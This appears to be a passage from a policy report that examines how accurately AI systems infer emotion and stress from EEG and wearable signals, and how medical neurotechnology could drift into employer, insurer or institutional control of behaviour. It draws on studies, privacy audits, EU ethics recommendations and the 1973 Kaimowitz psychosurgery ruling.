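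If researchers label all the sensor data they record during a sad film as "sad", a model trained on those labels may learn to recognise the film rather than the feeling. *Take it Personally* (Kunc, Kazienko and Saganowski, 2026) makes this criticism of many popular laboratory datasets. One such dataset is WESAD, in which 15 volunteers read neutral text, watched funny clips, meditated and took a standard social stress test. These activities differ in movement and breathing as well as in stress. *From Stress to Affect* (2026) acknowledges that its results on WESAD may partly reflect the activity.

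### Why accuracy falls on new people

Reported accuracy is often inflated because researchers test a model on the same people whose data trained it. Suppose they cut a four-minute recording into ten-second windows and divide these at random between training and testing. Neighbouring windows from one person look much alike, so the model can succeed by recognising the person and the film they were watching. *Modeling multiscale neural dynamics for EEG-based emotion recognition* reports almost perfect results on a standard dataset when the same people appeared in training and testing. It also lists what a model can learn about each person in such a test, including skull thickness and how well an electrode makes contact.

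Accuracy can drop steeply when a model is tested on people who were not in its training data. *Deception Detection from Five-Channel Wearable EEG on LieWaves* covers a related problem, telling lies from truth, where chance is 50%. The model correctly classified 99.9% of short windows from people in its training data, but only 66.7% of whole sessions from new people. *Trustworthy Stress Detection from Wearable Sensor Signals for Preventive Anxiety Monitoring* describes a similar drop in a three-class model that had scored above 98%, where chance is 33%.

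The review *Mapping EEG Metrics to Human Affective and Cognitive Models* reports that EEG emotion recognition in general is over 90% accurate on people whose data the system was trained on and 70–80% accurate on new people. It attributes the gap to individual differences in anatomy, brain-rhythm frequency and emotion regulation.

These ranges combine tasks of very different difficulty. Guessing among equally common classes gives 50% accuracy with two classes and 11% with nine, so an accuracy figure means little without the number of classes. *Cross-domain EEG-based Emotion Recognition with Contrastive Learning* (2025) tested a specialist model that matches EEG to text. *EEG-FM-Compass* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models pretrained on large EEG collections with simpler methods trained from scratch. *CSBrain* (2025) introduced another pretrained model. *MEDUSA* (Chatzichristodoulou,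 Kosmopoulou and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning entry in a competition to recognise emotion in natural speech.

| Task | Classes | Chance | Accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG, SEED, specialist model | 3 | 33% | 88.7% | *Cross-domain EEG-based Emotion Recognition with Contrastive Learning* |
| EEG, SEED-IV, specialist model | 4 | 25% | 73.5% | *Cross-domain EEG-based Emotion Recognition with Contrastive Learning* |
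| EEG, SEED, best pretrained model | 3 | 33% | 53.6% | Liu and colleagues |
| EEG, SEED, best model trained from scratch | 3 | 33% | 53.4% | Liu and colleagues |
| EEG, SEED-V, pretrained model | 5 | 20% | 40.9% | *CSBrain* |
| EEG, FACED, pretrained model | 9 | 11% | 57.5% | *CSBrain* |
| Natural speech | 8 | 12.5% | 43.2% | Chatzichristodoulou and colleagues |

All of these results beat chance, some by a wide margin. But the 88.7% and 53.6% results come from the same dataset, and both teams tested on new people. Liu and colleagues used general-purpose models and note that methods designed for a single task may do better. Even so, such a large gap suggests results depend heavily on the details of the method and the test. Pretraining has also helped less than one might expect. The best pretrained model on SEED was pretrained on about 27,000 hours of recordings, yet it beat a small network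 trained from scratch by only 0.2 percentage points.

Headline figures can also be hard to interpret without knowing how the model was tested and what it had to classify. *NeuroOnline* (2026) tested its model on 23 new people from the FACED dataset, but its SEED-V test used the same people in the same session, watching different film clips. *An ensemble deep learning framework for emotion recognition* reports 99% accuracy for nine emotions, using a consumer watch and headband in the laboratory, but the system treated each emotion as a separate yes-or-no question. Unless the researchers balanced the number of "yes" and "no" examples, a model that always answered "no" could be right about 89% of the time.

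### New days and daily life

A person's own signals vary with sleep, caffeine and the exact position of the sensor. This variation may be manageable in the laboratory, but it is much harder to handle in daily life. In laboratory data, the specialist model in the table still scored about 88% when researchers trained it on one SEED session and tested it on a later one.

Kunc and colleagues had volunteers wear smartwatches for four weeks and asked them from time to time whether they had just felt an intense emotion. The researchers scored their models' predictions of the answers with F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect model. On people whose data was not used in training, the best model scored 0.48, compared with 0.46 for random guessing. Training only on a person's own earlier days raised the score to 0.54, compared with 0.49 for guessing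 in that test. The same method scored 0.88 at telling whether people were moving, so the watches were recording usable signals.

That test may have been unusually hard. An earlier detector triggered many of the questions when it picked up signs of a strong emotion, so the "no" answers probably include many moments that looked emotional but weren't.

Commercial stress scores have a similar problem. *Associations between ecological momentary assessment and passive sensor data* (Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues, 2025) followed 781 students who wore a Garmin watch for three months and answered up to 352 short surveys. The watch data matched the students' answers well for sleep and weakly for tiredness. For most students, the two did not match at all for stress. Eiko Fried, one of the researchers, explains in Universiteit Leiden's *Does your smartwatch say you’re stressed?* (2025) that the heart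 also speeds up when someone is excited or sexually aroused. The watch might be measuring a bodily strain that people don't call stress. In that case, a manager who took the stress label at face value could misjudge an employee even if the reading was correct.

Some results from daily life are better. Singh and colleagues tested 16 types of model on 19 datasets of skin conductance and pulse. The models distinguished high from low arousal and, separately, pleasant from unpleasant feeling. Guessing would give an F1 of about 0.5 if the two classes were equally common. For 88 people recorded over five ordinary days, the best models reached 0.81 for arousal and 0.94 for pleasantness. For hospital nurses at work, they reached only 0.62 on both. These figures are somewhat inflated because they are the best of many models' results for each dataset. The best scores also range from 0.40 to 0.99 across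 the datasets, so a buyer can't assume a system that worked in one setting will work in another.

### Arousal, fatigue and attention

Broad states, such as arousal and fatigue, are generally easier to detect than specific emotions. Fear, anger and excitement can all raise the heart rate, but a system that detects only arousal does not need to tell them apart. Researchers can also check fatigue and mental effort against evidence other than a person's own account, such as drooping eyelids, slow reactions or the difficulty of a task.

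In Liu and colleagues' benchmark, the best model distinguished two levels of mental workload with 74% accuracy in people it had not been trained on, where chance is 50%. A traditional method reached 95.6% after training on 60% of each person's own data. For fatigue, which the benchmark measured as a continuous score, one network calibrated on a tenth of a person's data had a typical error more than a third lower than the best result on new people. Calibration helped less with emotion, though the comparison is rough because the amounts of calibration data differed. One film clip per emotion from the person being tested raised one pretrained model's score from 50% to 56% on three classes.

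Arousal isn't always easier to detect than pleasantness. In Singh and colleagues' results, the best arousal score was higher than the best pleasantness score in nine datasets, lower in nine and equal in one. Even a correct reading of a broad state can be easy to misinterpret. High arousal could be panic or enthusiasm, and a pupil who is concentrating hard may not be concentrating on the lesson.

### Do emotions have reliable outward signs?

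Even a perfect sensor can identify an emotion only if that emotion has a reasonably consistent pattern in the body. Psychologists disagree about whether emotions have such patterns, and much of the debate has been about facial expressions.

Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, concluded that the way people express an emotion varies with culture, situation and the individual. Angry people often don't scowl, and people often scowl for other reasons, such as concentration. The researchers therefore argue in the Association for Psychological Science's *Emotion-Detection Applications Built on Outdated Science, Report Warns* (2019) that software may detect facial movements but not their psychological meaning. Barrett's team later studied photographs of actors, who used a variety of faces for the same emotion and similar faces for different ones (Northeastern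 University, *You can't determine emotion from someone's facial movements*).

*Foundation of Affective Computing and Interaction* (2025) cites accuracy of up to 89% for recognising seven emotional states from the face, where random guessing would be right about 14% of the time. Such figures usually measure agreement with the label that researchers gave an image, which may not match what the person felt.

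Other researchers see much more regularity. Cowen and colleagues (abstract reproduced in Bownds, 2020) used neural networks to find 16 types of facial expression in 6 million videos from 144 countries. Each type tended to occur in particular social contexts, such as weddings or sports events. This is good evidence that expressions follow patterns across cultures, but it links expressions to occasions more than to feelings, since guests can smile at a wedding without being happy.

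Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, combined studies of how often emotions occur with their predicted facial expressions, and concluded that there was no meaningful link. A reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), argues that the same data show a substantial link, larger than 76% of the average effects found in personality and social psychology.

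Both sides have a point, because a link can be strong by the standards of psychology and still be too weak for judging one person from one expression. In *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, researchers could predict the average feeling about each of 2,185 evocative videos very accurately from viewers' faces, but individuals varied a great deal. In *More than just smiling*, raised cheeks were 28% more likely during amusement than across 22 positive emotions as a whole, which the researchers class as a small effect. A film studio could use average reactions to learn whether a scene is funny, but a manager looking at one employee's score has no average to rely on.

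According to Emotion Researcher's *Semantic Spaces, Big Data, and AI in Emotion Science*, everyone in the field accepts that expressions are partly consistent and partly variable, but they disagree about which parts are consistent and which vary.

The same difficulty arises with voices. *Benchmarking Open-Source Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Mandarin Spine Clinic Consultations* (2026) reports how closely human raters agreed when they labelled the emotions of patients and relatives. Agreement was 0.76 for happiness but only 0.23 for anger, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If human listeners can't agree on who sounds angry, a model that learns from their labels has little chance of identifying anger correctly.

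### When most alarms are false

Even a fairly good detector produces mostly false alarms when it looks for something uncommon. Suppose an employer screens 1,000 workers, of whom 50 are in distress. The system flags 80% of those in distress (its sensitivity) and clears 80% of the others (its specificity). Given the results above, that would be a respectable performance on new people.

| | In distress | Not in distress | Total |
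|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 190 | 230 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 760 | 770 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 230 flags, about 17%, are correct. The system classifies 800 workers correctly, while one that never flagged anybody would classify 950 correctly but help no one. For half of the flags to be correct at the same sensitivity, false alarms would have to fall from 190 to 40, which requires a specificity of about 96%.

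Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens after a worker is flagged. Flagged workers are more than three times as likely to be in distress as the average worker, so the system could be useful for deciding whom to offer confidential support. A false alarm would then lead to an awkward conversation. If the flags went to a manager who decides on shifts or promotions, 190 people could lose shifts or promotions because of false alarms.

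If errors were independent from week to week, a worker who was never in distress would have an 89% chance of at least one false flag in ten weekly checks. In practice, errors are more likely to recur in the same people. Kunc and colleagues excluded people with a body mass index of 30 or more because their optical signal was poor, and their study did not include people with heart disease or mental health disorders. They also warn that optical sensors can work less well on darker skin. An employer's workforce would probably include people from all of these groups.

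### How an inaccurate score can still change behaviour

An inaccurate detector can still influence people if its scores have consequences and people can do something to change them. In a hypothetical call centre, software scores workers' voices for cheerfulness each shift, and a low score costs a worker £50. If sounding cheerful cuts the chance of a low score from 30% to 20%, it saves the worker an average of £5 per shift. The saving is the same whatever the worker feels, and even if most low scores are mistakes. Workers can't tell in advance when the system will make a mistake, so they have a reason to sound cheerful all the time.

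This is regulatory use without any stimulation, because the workers adjust themselves.

How people adjust their behaviour would depend on the signal being measured. They can put on an expression for a camera or a tone of voice for a microphone. Heart rate and skin conductance are harder to fake, so people might avoid situations that raise them, such as difficult calls or arguments with a supervisor. If nothing the wearer did affected the score, it could not push their behaviour in any particular direction, though it could still worry them.

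The accuracy studies described here did not test how people behave when a score affects their pay or prospects. Fried mentions people who rely on their smartwatches to guide their habits but does not measure how much wrong scores change what they do, so for now the argument is based on people's incentives.

If people did adjust, the detector would probably become less accurate. Researchers usually train these models on volunteers who gain nothing by hiding their feelings, whereas employees might gain a lot. Personal calibration improved accuracy in several of the studies, but it might not help here because it often depends on honest ratings, as Sarah's biomarker did. The employer might then see scores rise and wrongly conclude that the staff had become happier.

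## How could a therapeutic device become a tool for managing behaviour?

A therapeutic device could become a tool for managing behaviour in at least six ways. Doctors could start using it for ordinary traits as well as disorders. A software update could change what it measures or the outcome it is set to produce. Companies could use patients' data to build products for other purposes, or sell a medical technique as a wellness product. An institution could make a job or a discount depend on wearing the device. And a supplier could change the terms once the wearer relies on the device.

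Companies already train consumer AI on hospital recordings and sell brain sensors to healthy people, though neither practice manages anyone's behaviour. The other routes have partial precedents, but there is no well-documented case of a remote update giving a mood implant a new target.

### From single devices to platforms

Several of these routes are easier when a device is also a platform, meaning equipment that can support many functions. A typical BCI platform has hardware that records a signal, apps that use it, an AI model that interprets it, often on the company's servers, and an account that links the results to a person. The company can add an app without changing the hardware, or replace the model for every user at once. The account also allows scores recorded at home to be used at work.

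The Meta Neural Band, a wristband that reads muscle signals, shows how a sensor can gain new uses. *All the World's Neural Data, No Common Rule*, an advisory by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), describes how Meta extended the band's use from its AI glasses to a car's entertainment system in a demonstration with Garmin. Some users can also write messages by moving a finger on any surface. These additions seem harmless, and users probably welcome them, but none required users to buy a new wristband.

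AI makes such additions cheaper. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (Hanley, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) describes general-purpose models that learn from large collections of brain recordings. Developers hide a short stretch of a recording and train the model to predict it from what comes before and after. After tens of thousands of these predictions, the model has learned how brain signals normally behave, and developers can adapt it to a new task with few labelled examples. Hanley and colleagues expect that a company with a sleep headband could add mood monitoring or focus management for a fraction of the previous cost.

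They also expect better accuracy, but in Liu and colleagues' benchmark, pretraining barely helped models recognise emotions in new people. AI may therefore make mood features cheap well before they are accurate.

Current devices differ a lot in what they can do:

| Device | What it reads | How it acts on the wearer | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroPace RNS System (implant) | Brain activity | Electrical pulses | Epilepsy; depression in small studies |
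| Adaptive DBS (implant) | Brain activity | Adjustable electrical current | Parkinson's disease |
| DeepAxtiv (implant) | Brain activity | Electrical stimulation | Depression (experimental) |
| Neuralink, Paradromics and Synchron computer-control implants | Brain activity | No stimulation | Communication and computer use for disabled people |
| Muse headband | Scalp EEG | Sound that responds to brain activity | Meditation and sleep |
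| NextSense Smartbuds | EEG from earbuds | Sound meant to deepen sleep | Sleep |
| Meta Neural Band | Muscle signals at the wrist | No stimulation | Controlling other devices |

The implants with the most impressive results in reading the brain are not designed to change mood. *Mental privacy* cites an accuracy of up to 97.5% for decoding the attempted speech of people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that causes paralysis. But someone trying to speak produces a specific signal on purpose, and success at decoding that signal doesn't carry over to decoding mood. Among the devices in the table, only DeepAxtiv and the experimental version of the RNS System both read the brain and stimulate it to relieve depression. The consumer devices that act on the wearer use sound, which people can hear and switch off.

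### Treating a trait instead of a disorder

Irritability often accompanies depression, so a doctor who treats depression with a stimulator may see the patient's temper improve too. Researchers might then test the device on people with other diagnoses who are severely irritable, and later on people with no diagnosis whose temper causes trouble at home or at work. Each step would look like a small extension of the one before.

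If a device's use expands from treating depression to treating irritability, the person asking for treatment may change. People with depression usually suffer from it themselves, but a spouse or supervisor may be the one complaining about irritability. The device could then serve that person's goals more than the wearer's, even if a doctor still prescribes it.

So far, the nearest precedents, such as the RNS System's move from epilepsy into psychiatry, have stayed within medicine. Consumer companies have gone further. *Towards an EU Neurotechnology Strategy*, a white paper from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, notes that companies increasingly market products for stress, focus, burnout and mood, which concern healthy people as well as patients.

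AI could speed this up by making new labels easier to produce. Hanley and colleagues describe a model, BrainWave, that needed fewer than ten examples to distinguish children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder from other children. If a similar model could learn to label people as irritable, the lack of a medical diagnosis for irritability would no longer be much of an obstacle to measuring it, though the label might be unreliable.

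For implants, the main barrier is the need to show that each new use works and justifies surgery. If a regulator required separate trials for irritability, that would probably stop most manufacturers from promoting implants to treat it. Doctors could still prescribe them off-label, so somebody would also have to monitor what doctors use them for.

### Changing the estimate or the target by software

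In a closed-loop device, both the estimate and the target can change without surgery. People in the Parkinson's trial switched between adaptive modes while keeping the same implant, with their doctors' knowledge and for their own benefit. A remote update could in principle make a similar change in thousands of devices at once.

Locking the target would not be enough, because a software update could change how the device scores mood. In the invented example of a mood controller, the device delivered 0.1 mA for every point by which estimated mood fell below 50. Suppose an update makes the software score the same brain activity ten points lower. A mood that used to count as 40 now counts as 30, and the starting current doubles from 1 mA to 2 mA. Raising the target to 60 would have had the same effect, but after the update the company could truthfully tell patients that their target had not changed.

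Such a change might also be hard to notice. A user can see when an update makes a BCI move a cursor the wrong way, but someone whose mood implant becomes a little more active has no equally clear way to check, and may think they are just having a good week.

Hanley and colleagues report that Muse has begun to use general models in its headbands, including for sleep, and that Synchron has announced one to work alongside its implant. These models could improve both products, and neither case is an example of a company changing someone's mood target.

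The obvious way to block this route is to require the patient and the clinician to approve any change to the estimate, the target or the limits on stimulation. They would need to see how the new version behaves on the patient's own past recordings, because they can't judge the dose from a version number. Security repairs that don't affect the dose could be exempt, but this exemption would be hard to apply if a company presented one update as both a repair and an improvement.

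### Training other products on patients' data

Consumer neurotechnology companies have already trained AI models on brain recordings from hospital patients. The Temple University Hospital EEG Data Corpus contains recordings from more than 14,000 patients, which Hanley and colleagues date to the early 2000s. The university shares them with researchers, who have long used them to study seizures and test software. Emotiv, which specialises in consumer wellness and neuromarketing, has since trained a brain foundation model on these recordings and its own data. Neurosity, another consumer company, built an open-source model from the same recordings.

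Foundation models create demand for old recordings because they can learn from them without labels. Hanley and colleagues contrast a traditional epilepsy detector, which might train on about 80 hours of EEG, with BrainWave, which trained on more than 40,000 hours. They also expect a market to develop in which companies collect brain data mainly to license it. The first such services already exist.

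The first of two separate risks is to the patients whose recordings were used to train the model. For instance, someone might work out that a particular headband user had once taken part in an epilepsy study. Researchers have shown that such attacks can work on some brain-imaging and EEG models, but Hanley and colleagues know of no demonstration on a brain foundation model.

The other risk is to people who never gave any data. If a company used hospital recordings to build a better attention detector, an employer could use the detector on staff who were never patients there. Neither the patients' consent nor the removal of their names would protect those workers. Protecting them would require rules about how people may use the finished model.

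Patients seem to have mixed feelings about sharing neural data. Participants interviewed for *Ethical implications of neurotechnology in industry-academia partnerships* generally supported it, but 7 of the 16 had concerns, particularly where data might reveal emotions or thoughts. A ban on reusing data would therefore go against what many patients want and hold back medical research. Archives could instead attach conditions to future use, such as forbidding its use in products that monitor workers, but these conditions would be much harder to impose on copies people have already downloaded.

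A UN report warns that authorities could also obtain brain data from consumer devices or use it in court, according to Inside BCI's *UN Secretary-General recommends banning coercive use of neurotechnology in justice systems* (2026).

### Selling a medical technique as wellness

Doctors used EEG long before companies put it into headbands and earbuds. A company that sells an EEG device for "focus" or "sleep", without claiming that it treats a disease, can avoid many of the rules for medical devices. The EDPS points out that brain measurement has also moved into marketing, where several multinational companies pay for research into how people's brains respond to advertisements.

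Consumer neurotechnology companies now outnumber medical ones, making up around 56–60% of the 271 companies analysed in a white paper by the Centre for Future Generations. That share is weak evidence of how many people use the products, and most of the mature companies are medical, according to the white paper.

Buyers can't always tell whether a product is medically certified. At an event held by the European Brain Council, a speaker said that half of the companies in one analysis did not disclose in their terms and conditions that their products lacked medical certification. The speaker worried that people might delay proper treatment.

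The more important effect for managing behaviour is that a wellness product involves no doctor and often has no precise purpose. A hospital that used a seizure detector to monitor how attentive its staff were would obviously be changing the device's purpose, but a school that buys a "focus" headband for its pupils is using it much as advertised.

Stricter rules on what companies may claim could slow this route. The Centre for Future Generations recommends such rules, along with compulsory labels on safety and effectiveness, but considers the full medical-device rules disproportionate for wellness products. Accurate labels would mainly help people who choose their own device, and would do less for a pupil whose school has chosen it.

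### Making a job, benefit or discount depend on use

An institution can turn a device into a tool for managing people just by attaching a consequence to wearing it or to the result, as in the hypothetical version of Sarah's case. This is the most direct route to regulatory use.

Davis Wright Tremaine found no major provider whose terms of service explicitly prohibit the use of its device's outputs in employment or insurance decisions. Companies typically restrict their products to personal, non-commercial use, which might discourage an employer from buying them in bulk. But this restriction is in a contract between the company and the wearer, so it doesn't stop an employer from asking the wearer for a score. A statement that the score "is not a medical diagnosis" also doesn't prevent an insurer from wanting it or a court from demanding it in a custody case.

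A discount can put pressure on people to share their data even when they are formally free to refuse. An insurer with 1,000 customers, each paying £1,000 a year, might offer £100 off to anyone who shares stress scores from a wearable. If 800 people accept, the insurer would have to raise the standard price to £1,080 to keep its total income the same. Customers who share their scores would then pay £980, which is £20 less than before, and those who refuse would pay £80 more than before, even though the insurer has advertised only a discount.

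This example leaves out competition, which might keep the standard price down, and any savings from healthier customers. But if nearly everyone accepted, the few who refused might start to look as if they had something to hide.

Companies already use related technology at work. Davis Wright Tremaine describes manufacturers that track workers' eyes to record patterns of attention, for purposes including training and efficiency. Employers, schools and states have also used brain sensors on people who had little choice. Those cases are better evidence about this route than thought experiments are.

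Consent is a weak barrier here because the institution controls what happens to people who withhold it. Forbidding employers and insurers to request the data would protect people better, at least if the ban also covered voluntary offers and discounts. The EU's AI Act partly does this by banning most emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, but the United States has no federal equivalent.

### Depending on a company that can change the terms

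A patient whose depression returns when the stimulation stops has little power to bargain with the manufacturer. If the manufacturer introduced a subscription or asked for more data, the patient might accept terms that a new customer would refuse. The manufacturer could apply this pressure without threatening anyone, by ending support for the old version.

The nearest precedent is Second Sight, an American company that stopped supporting its retinal implants for blind people around 2020, after running into financial trouble. Some people were left with implants they could no longer count on anyone to repair. The company gained no power over how they behaved, but the case shows how completely a patient can depend on a supplier's finances.

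According to Newsroom America, volunteers in brain-computer interface trials published guidelines in November 2026 that urge researchers to maintain implants after trials end. The European Brain Council's *European Charter for the Responsible Development of NeuroTechnologies* (2025) also calls for lifelong continuity of care for people with neural prostheses.

Continuity of care would remove much of a company's leverage if it covered parts, software and access to a clinician without requiring new concessions from patients. It would need funding that continued even if the company went bankrupt. It would also have to cover safe removal, because a patient who can't have an implant removed is still dependent.

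Users of consumer headbands can stop using them more easily. They might lose years of sleep records or a program they find helpful, but they rarely face anything like a relapse of severe depression. For them, the main issue is usually what the company may do with the data it already has.

### What privacy policies allow

Many neurotechnology companies have given themselves wide freedom to use their customers' data, or have failed to say what they do with it. In April 2024 the Neurorights Foundation, which campaigns for legal protection of the brain, published *Safeguarding Brain Data* (Genser, Damianos and Yuste, 2024), an audit of 30 companies that sold neurotechnology online. The audit compared the companies' privacy policies and user agreements with international standards.

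| What the policies said | Companies (out of 30) |
|---|---|
| Mentioned neural data explicitly | 13 |
| Allowed sharing of personal information with third parties in some circumstances | 20 |
| Implied that the company sold data | 2 |
| Stated that the company did not sell data | 4 |
| Let users withdraw consent in some circumstances | 16 |
| Gave users a right to delete data | 14 |
| Promised to notify users meaningfully of policy changes | 10 |
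| Warned that data could pass to a new owner in a merger or sale | 12 |

The audit's best-known finding is that 29 of the 30 companies appeared to have access to users' neural data without meaningful limits. It also concluded that 29 companies could share data with third parties, but only 20 had policies that allowed this. The researchers counted the other nine because their position was unclear. Similarly, 24 companies did not mention selling data. That silence leaves users unprotected, but it isn't evidence that a company sells their data.

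Genser and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only documents and make no claims about the companies' intentions. A company may handle data more or less carefully than its policy suggests. The audit is more informative about what could change later. Two-thirds of the companies did not commit to properly notifying users of new terms, so a customer who had read the original policy could easily fail to notice that it no longer applied.

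More recent accounts suggest limited improvement. The Open Knowledge Foundation's *The neurotech booth at RightsCon that never happened* (2026) describes wellness apps' privacy policies as ambiguous and finds that companies still reserve the right to use data for secondary purposes. Hanley and colleagues report that some companies can keep data after users delete their accounts.

US state law has changed more. *The New Landscape of Neural Data Privacy Laws* (Issar, Shugrue and Houghtlin, 2026) lists California, Colorado, Connecticut and Montana as states that regulate neural data. Vermont has since recognised several neurological rights, but the state's law contains no means of enforcing them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

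### The European Group on Ethics on "neuro-AI infrastructures"

Better privacy policies would still leave most of the six routes open. The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (EGE), which advises the European Commission, made a similar argument in a statement on 8 September 2026. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI* calls for regulators to look at whole systems, not only at individual devices or people's data.

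The EGE uses the term "neuro-AI infrastructures" for the systems through which organisations collect, process and reuse neural data to build and run AI-powered neurotechnology. The term covers devices, data pipelines, models, cloud services and interfaces, as well as business practices and institutional arrangements. The infrastructure can therefore include the employer's contract and the policy for dealing with tired drivers, along with the headband itself.

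The EGE finds data protection too narrow for two reasons. First, neuro-AI systems may be able to infer mental states, adapt to each user, personalise their influence and shape thinking through continuous feedback, which goes beyond holding information about people. Second, those who build the infrastructure make political, economic and moral choices that also affect people whose data they do not hold.

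A haulage company could store its drivers' fatigue scores securely, let drivers see them, delete them after a week, and still use each score to decide who gets the best-paid shifts. The drivers' privacy would be fairly well protected, but the company would be steering their behaviour. Data-protection law contains broader principles, such as fairness, which might restrict some of this, but it was not designed to determine how much control an employer should have over someone's alertness or mood.

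The EGE's five recommendations, as summarised in ERA Portal Austria's *Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance* (2026), are to:

- define and strengthen protection for neural data, and for inferences drawn from it, in EU data-protection law
- ensure that developers build brain foundation models and related infrastructure responsibly
- protect people from disproportionate control where others use neural data or inferences in decisions with serious consequences
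- build European capacity to govern this infrastructure in the public interest
- check whether existing EU rules are adequate for neuro-AI systems.

The first recommendation shows that the EGE wants to add to data protection rather than replace it. The third is the most relevant to regulatory use, because it concerns control over a person and would apply whether or not anyone had mishandled their data. Much would depend on what counts as "disproportionate".

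The EGE compares the potential of neuro-AI with that of large language models, but concedes that many of the capabilities it discusses "remain unevenly developed" and that governance should be proportionate to present capabilities as well as plausible future ones. Large language models already influence people through ordinary conversation, without any sensor. No brain device has comparable influence, and the mixed results on depression and emotion detection give little reason to expect that to change soon.

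The definition is broad enough to cover cases where no single organisation does anything very alarming, such as when a hospital shares recordings, a developer trains a model on them and an employer buys the result. But when so many organisations belong to one infrastructure, each can say that another is responsible for the harm. A regulator would still have to decide who must do what.

### Expansions that failed or stalled

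So far, several expansions of medical neurotechnology that companies or researchers wanted have failed or moved slowly, including some that would have helped people who were very ill. Its spread into everyday control through these routes therefore does not seem inevitable.

DBS for depression best shows how the need for evidence can slow a device's spread to new uses. The equipment already existed, surgeons knew how to implant it, and many patients had run out of alternatives, but its spread stopped, at least for a while, after two sham-controlled trials failed. The RNS System has also spread slowly. Twelve years after it was approved for epilepsy, Langbein and colleagues had only a handful of psychiatric patients to review.

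Efforts to enhance healthy people have made even less progress. Nexithon Technologies' *The Rules for Brain Augmentation Arrived Before the Augmentation* (2026) describes a report in which RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations found that no BCI on sale had demonstrated robust augmentation beyond normal human ability in real-world conditions.

Consumer headsets have struggled because their data are noisy and people have doubted that they work. Hanley and colleagues explain that sensors on the scalp or in the ear pick up jaw and face movements, and that the signal gets worse when hair is in the way. Large technology companies have shown interest for years, but this has not always led to products. Apple applied for a patent on earbuds with EEG sensors in 2023, but Hanley and colleagues write that it has not announced any plans.

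These obstacles are a good reason to worry less about implants. Better AI might help find a reliable signal for mood, but healthy people would still need surgery to get an implant.

Wearables give more cause for concern than implants. A manufacturer has to prove that an implant treats depression before marketing it for that purpose, but an employer can often introduce a score for focus or stress without proving that it measures either. Even an inaccurate score can change what people do if it affects their pay. The main check on consumer headsets has been that disappointed customers stop using them, but an employee who thinks a headset is useless may have to keep wearing it.

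## Where have such devices already been used to manage people?

Hospitals, prisons, police forces, schools and employers have all used devices that read or act on the nervous system to manage people's behaviour. No institution in the cases described here controlled people's moods with an AI-driven closed-loop device, and the harshest cases involved no AI.

Some uses are established because a court, a regulator or a published trial documented them. For others, the only evidence is press reports or the claims of companies that sell or use the devices.

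### Surgery and electrodes for violent behaviour

Psychosurgery destroys or disconnects brain tissue to change a person's emotions or behaviour. American surgeons began practising it in 1936, with the first US lobotomies. By the early 1970s lobotomies were rare, but Gold, in a legal commentary of that period, put the number of psychosurgical operations at several hundred a year. Nobody had yet challenged the practice in court.

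Some of these operations were meant to reduce violence. In *Violence and the Brain*, the neurosurgeon Vernon Mark and the psychiatrist Frank Ervin described how brain surgery might be applied to violent behaviour. One common site was the amygdala, where Sarah's doctors later placed a sensor. In *Kaimowitz v. Department of Mental Health for the State of Michigan* (1973), the first American judgment on psychosurgery, the Wayne County Circuit Court noted that surgeons had operated on the amygdala to calm hyperactive children and to make children with intellectual disabilities easier to manage in institutions. A leading practitioner called such work "sedative neurosurgery", but if the aim was to keep wards quiet, it was regulatory use.

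The physiologist José Delgado developed a radio-controlled implant that could record from the brain and stimulate it, and worked with Mark and Ervin to test it in people with epilepsy. John Horgan's *The Forgotten Era of Brain Chips* (2005) describes his experiment on a chimpanzee called Paddy. Whenever the equipment detected a certain pattern in her amygdala, it stimulated another part of her brain, causing an unpleasant sensation. Within six days the pattern had almost disappeared, and Paddy had become quieter, less attentive and less motivated. By about 1970, researchers had built a closed-loop system that subdued an animal without using machine learning.

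### Can a detained person consent?

The Michigan case began with a study that the state legislature funded. In 1972, two doctors at the Lafayette Clinic, a state psychiatric facility, proposed to compare surgery on the amygdala with a drug that acts on male hormones, as ways of controlling aggression in men held in institutions. They wanted 24 subjects whom the state had committed as "criminal sexual psychopaths", but found only one suitable candidate for surgery, whom the court called John Doe.

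Doe had spent 17 years in a state hospital. Prosecutors had charged him with murdering and raping a student nurse, but a court committed him in 1955 without a criminal trial. He and his parents gave written consent to the brain surgery. One committee approved the science, and a second, made up of a law professor, a priest and an accountant, approved the consent.

The doctors planned to put electrodes deep in Doe's brain around 15 January 1973. Earlier that month a lawyer, Gabe Kaimowitz, heard about the plan and told the Detroit Free Press. The publicity led the state to stop funding the study, and the doctors dropped it. The judges continued with the case because nothing prevented the state from starting again. They also found Doe's detention unconstitutional and ordered his release.

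In July 1973 the court ruled that people held involuntarily in a mental hospital could not give valid consent to experimental psychosurgery. Valid consent had to be competent, informed and voluntary, and the judges found problems with each requirement:

- Competence. Doe may have been intelligent enough to follow an explanation, but he had lived for years in a place where other people made nearly all his decisions. He testified that it was extraordinary for a doctor to ask what he wanted.
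- Knowledge. Doctors knew too little about the operation to explain its risks properly. Surgery on the amygdala could increase rage as well as reduce it, and every witness agreed that it gave no assurance that a dangerous person could safely return to the community.
- Voluntariness. Doe's release might depend on pleasing the hospital, which also decided whether he could have a lamp in his room or go on a picnic with his family. He had agreed partly to show that he was a cooperative patient.

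The doctors' lawyer objected that every hospital patient is under pressure, and that a competent doctor can get almost anyone to agree to almost anything. The judges answered that, if so, there was even more reason to doubt a detained patient's consent. The defence also cited letters from 13 other men at Doe's hospital, who had written that they did not want the surgery, as evidence that detainees could choose. The court called the letters irrelevant. That seems too dismissive, since they show that some detainees felt able to refuse. But all the pressure in the hospital was to agree, so a refusal is better evidence of a free choice than an agreement would be.

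The judges also relied on the First Amendment, which protects the expression of ideas. They argued that this protection would be meaningless unless it also covered a person's ability to generate ideas. An operation that blunted emotion and memory could damage that ability.

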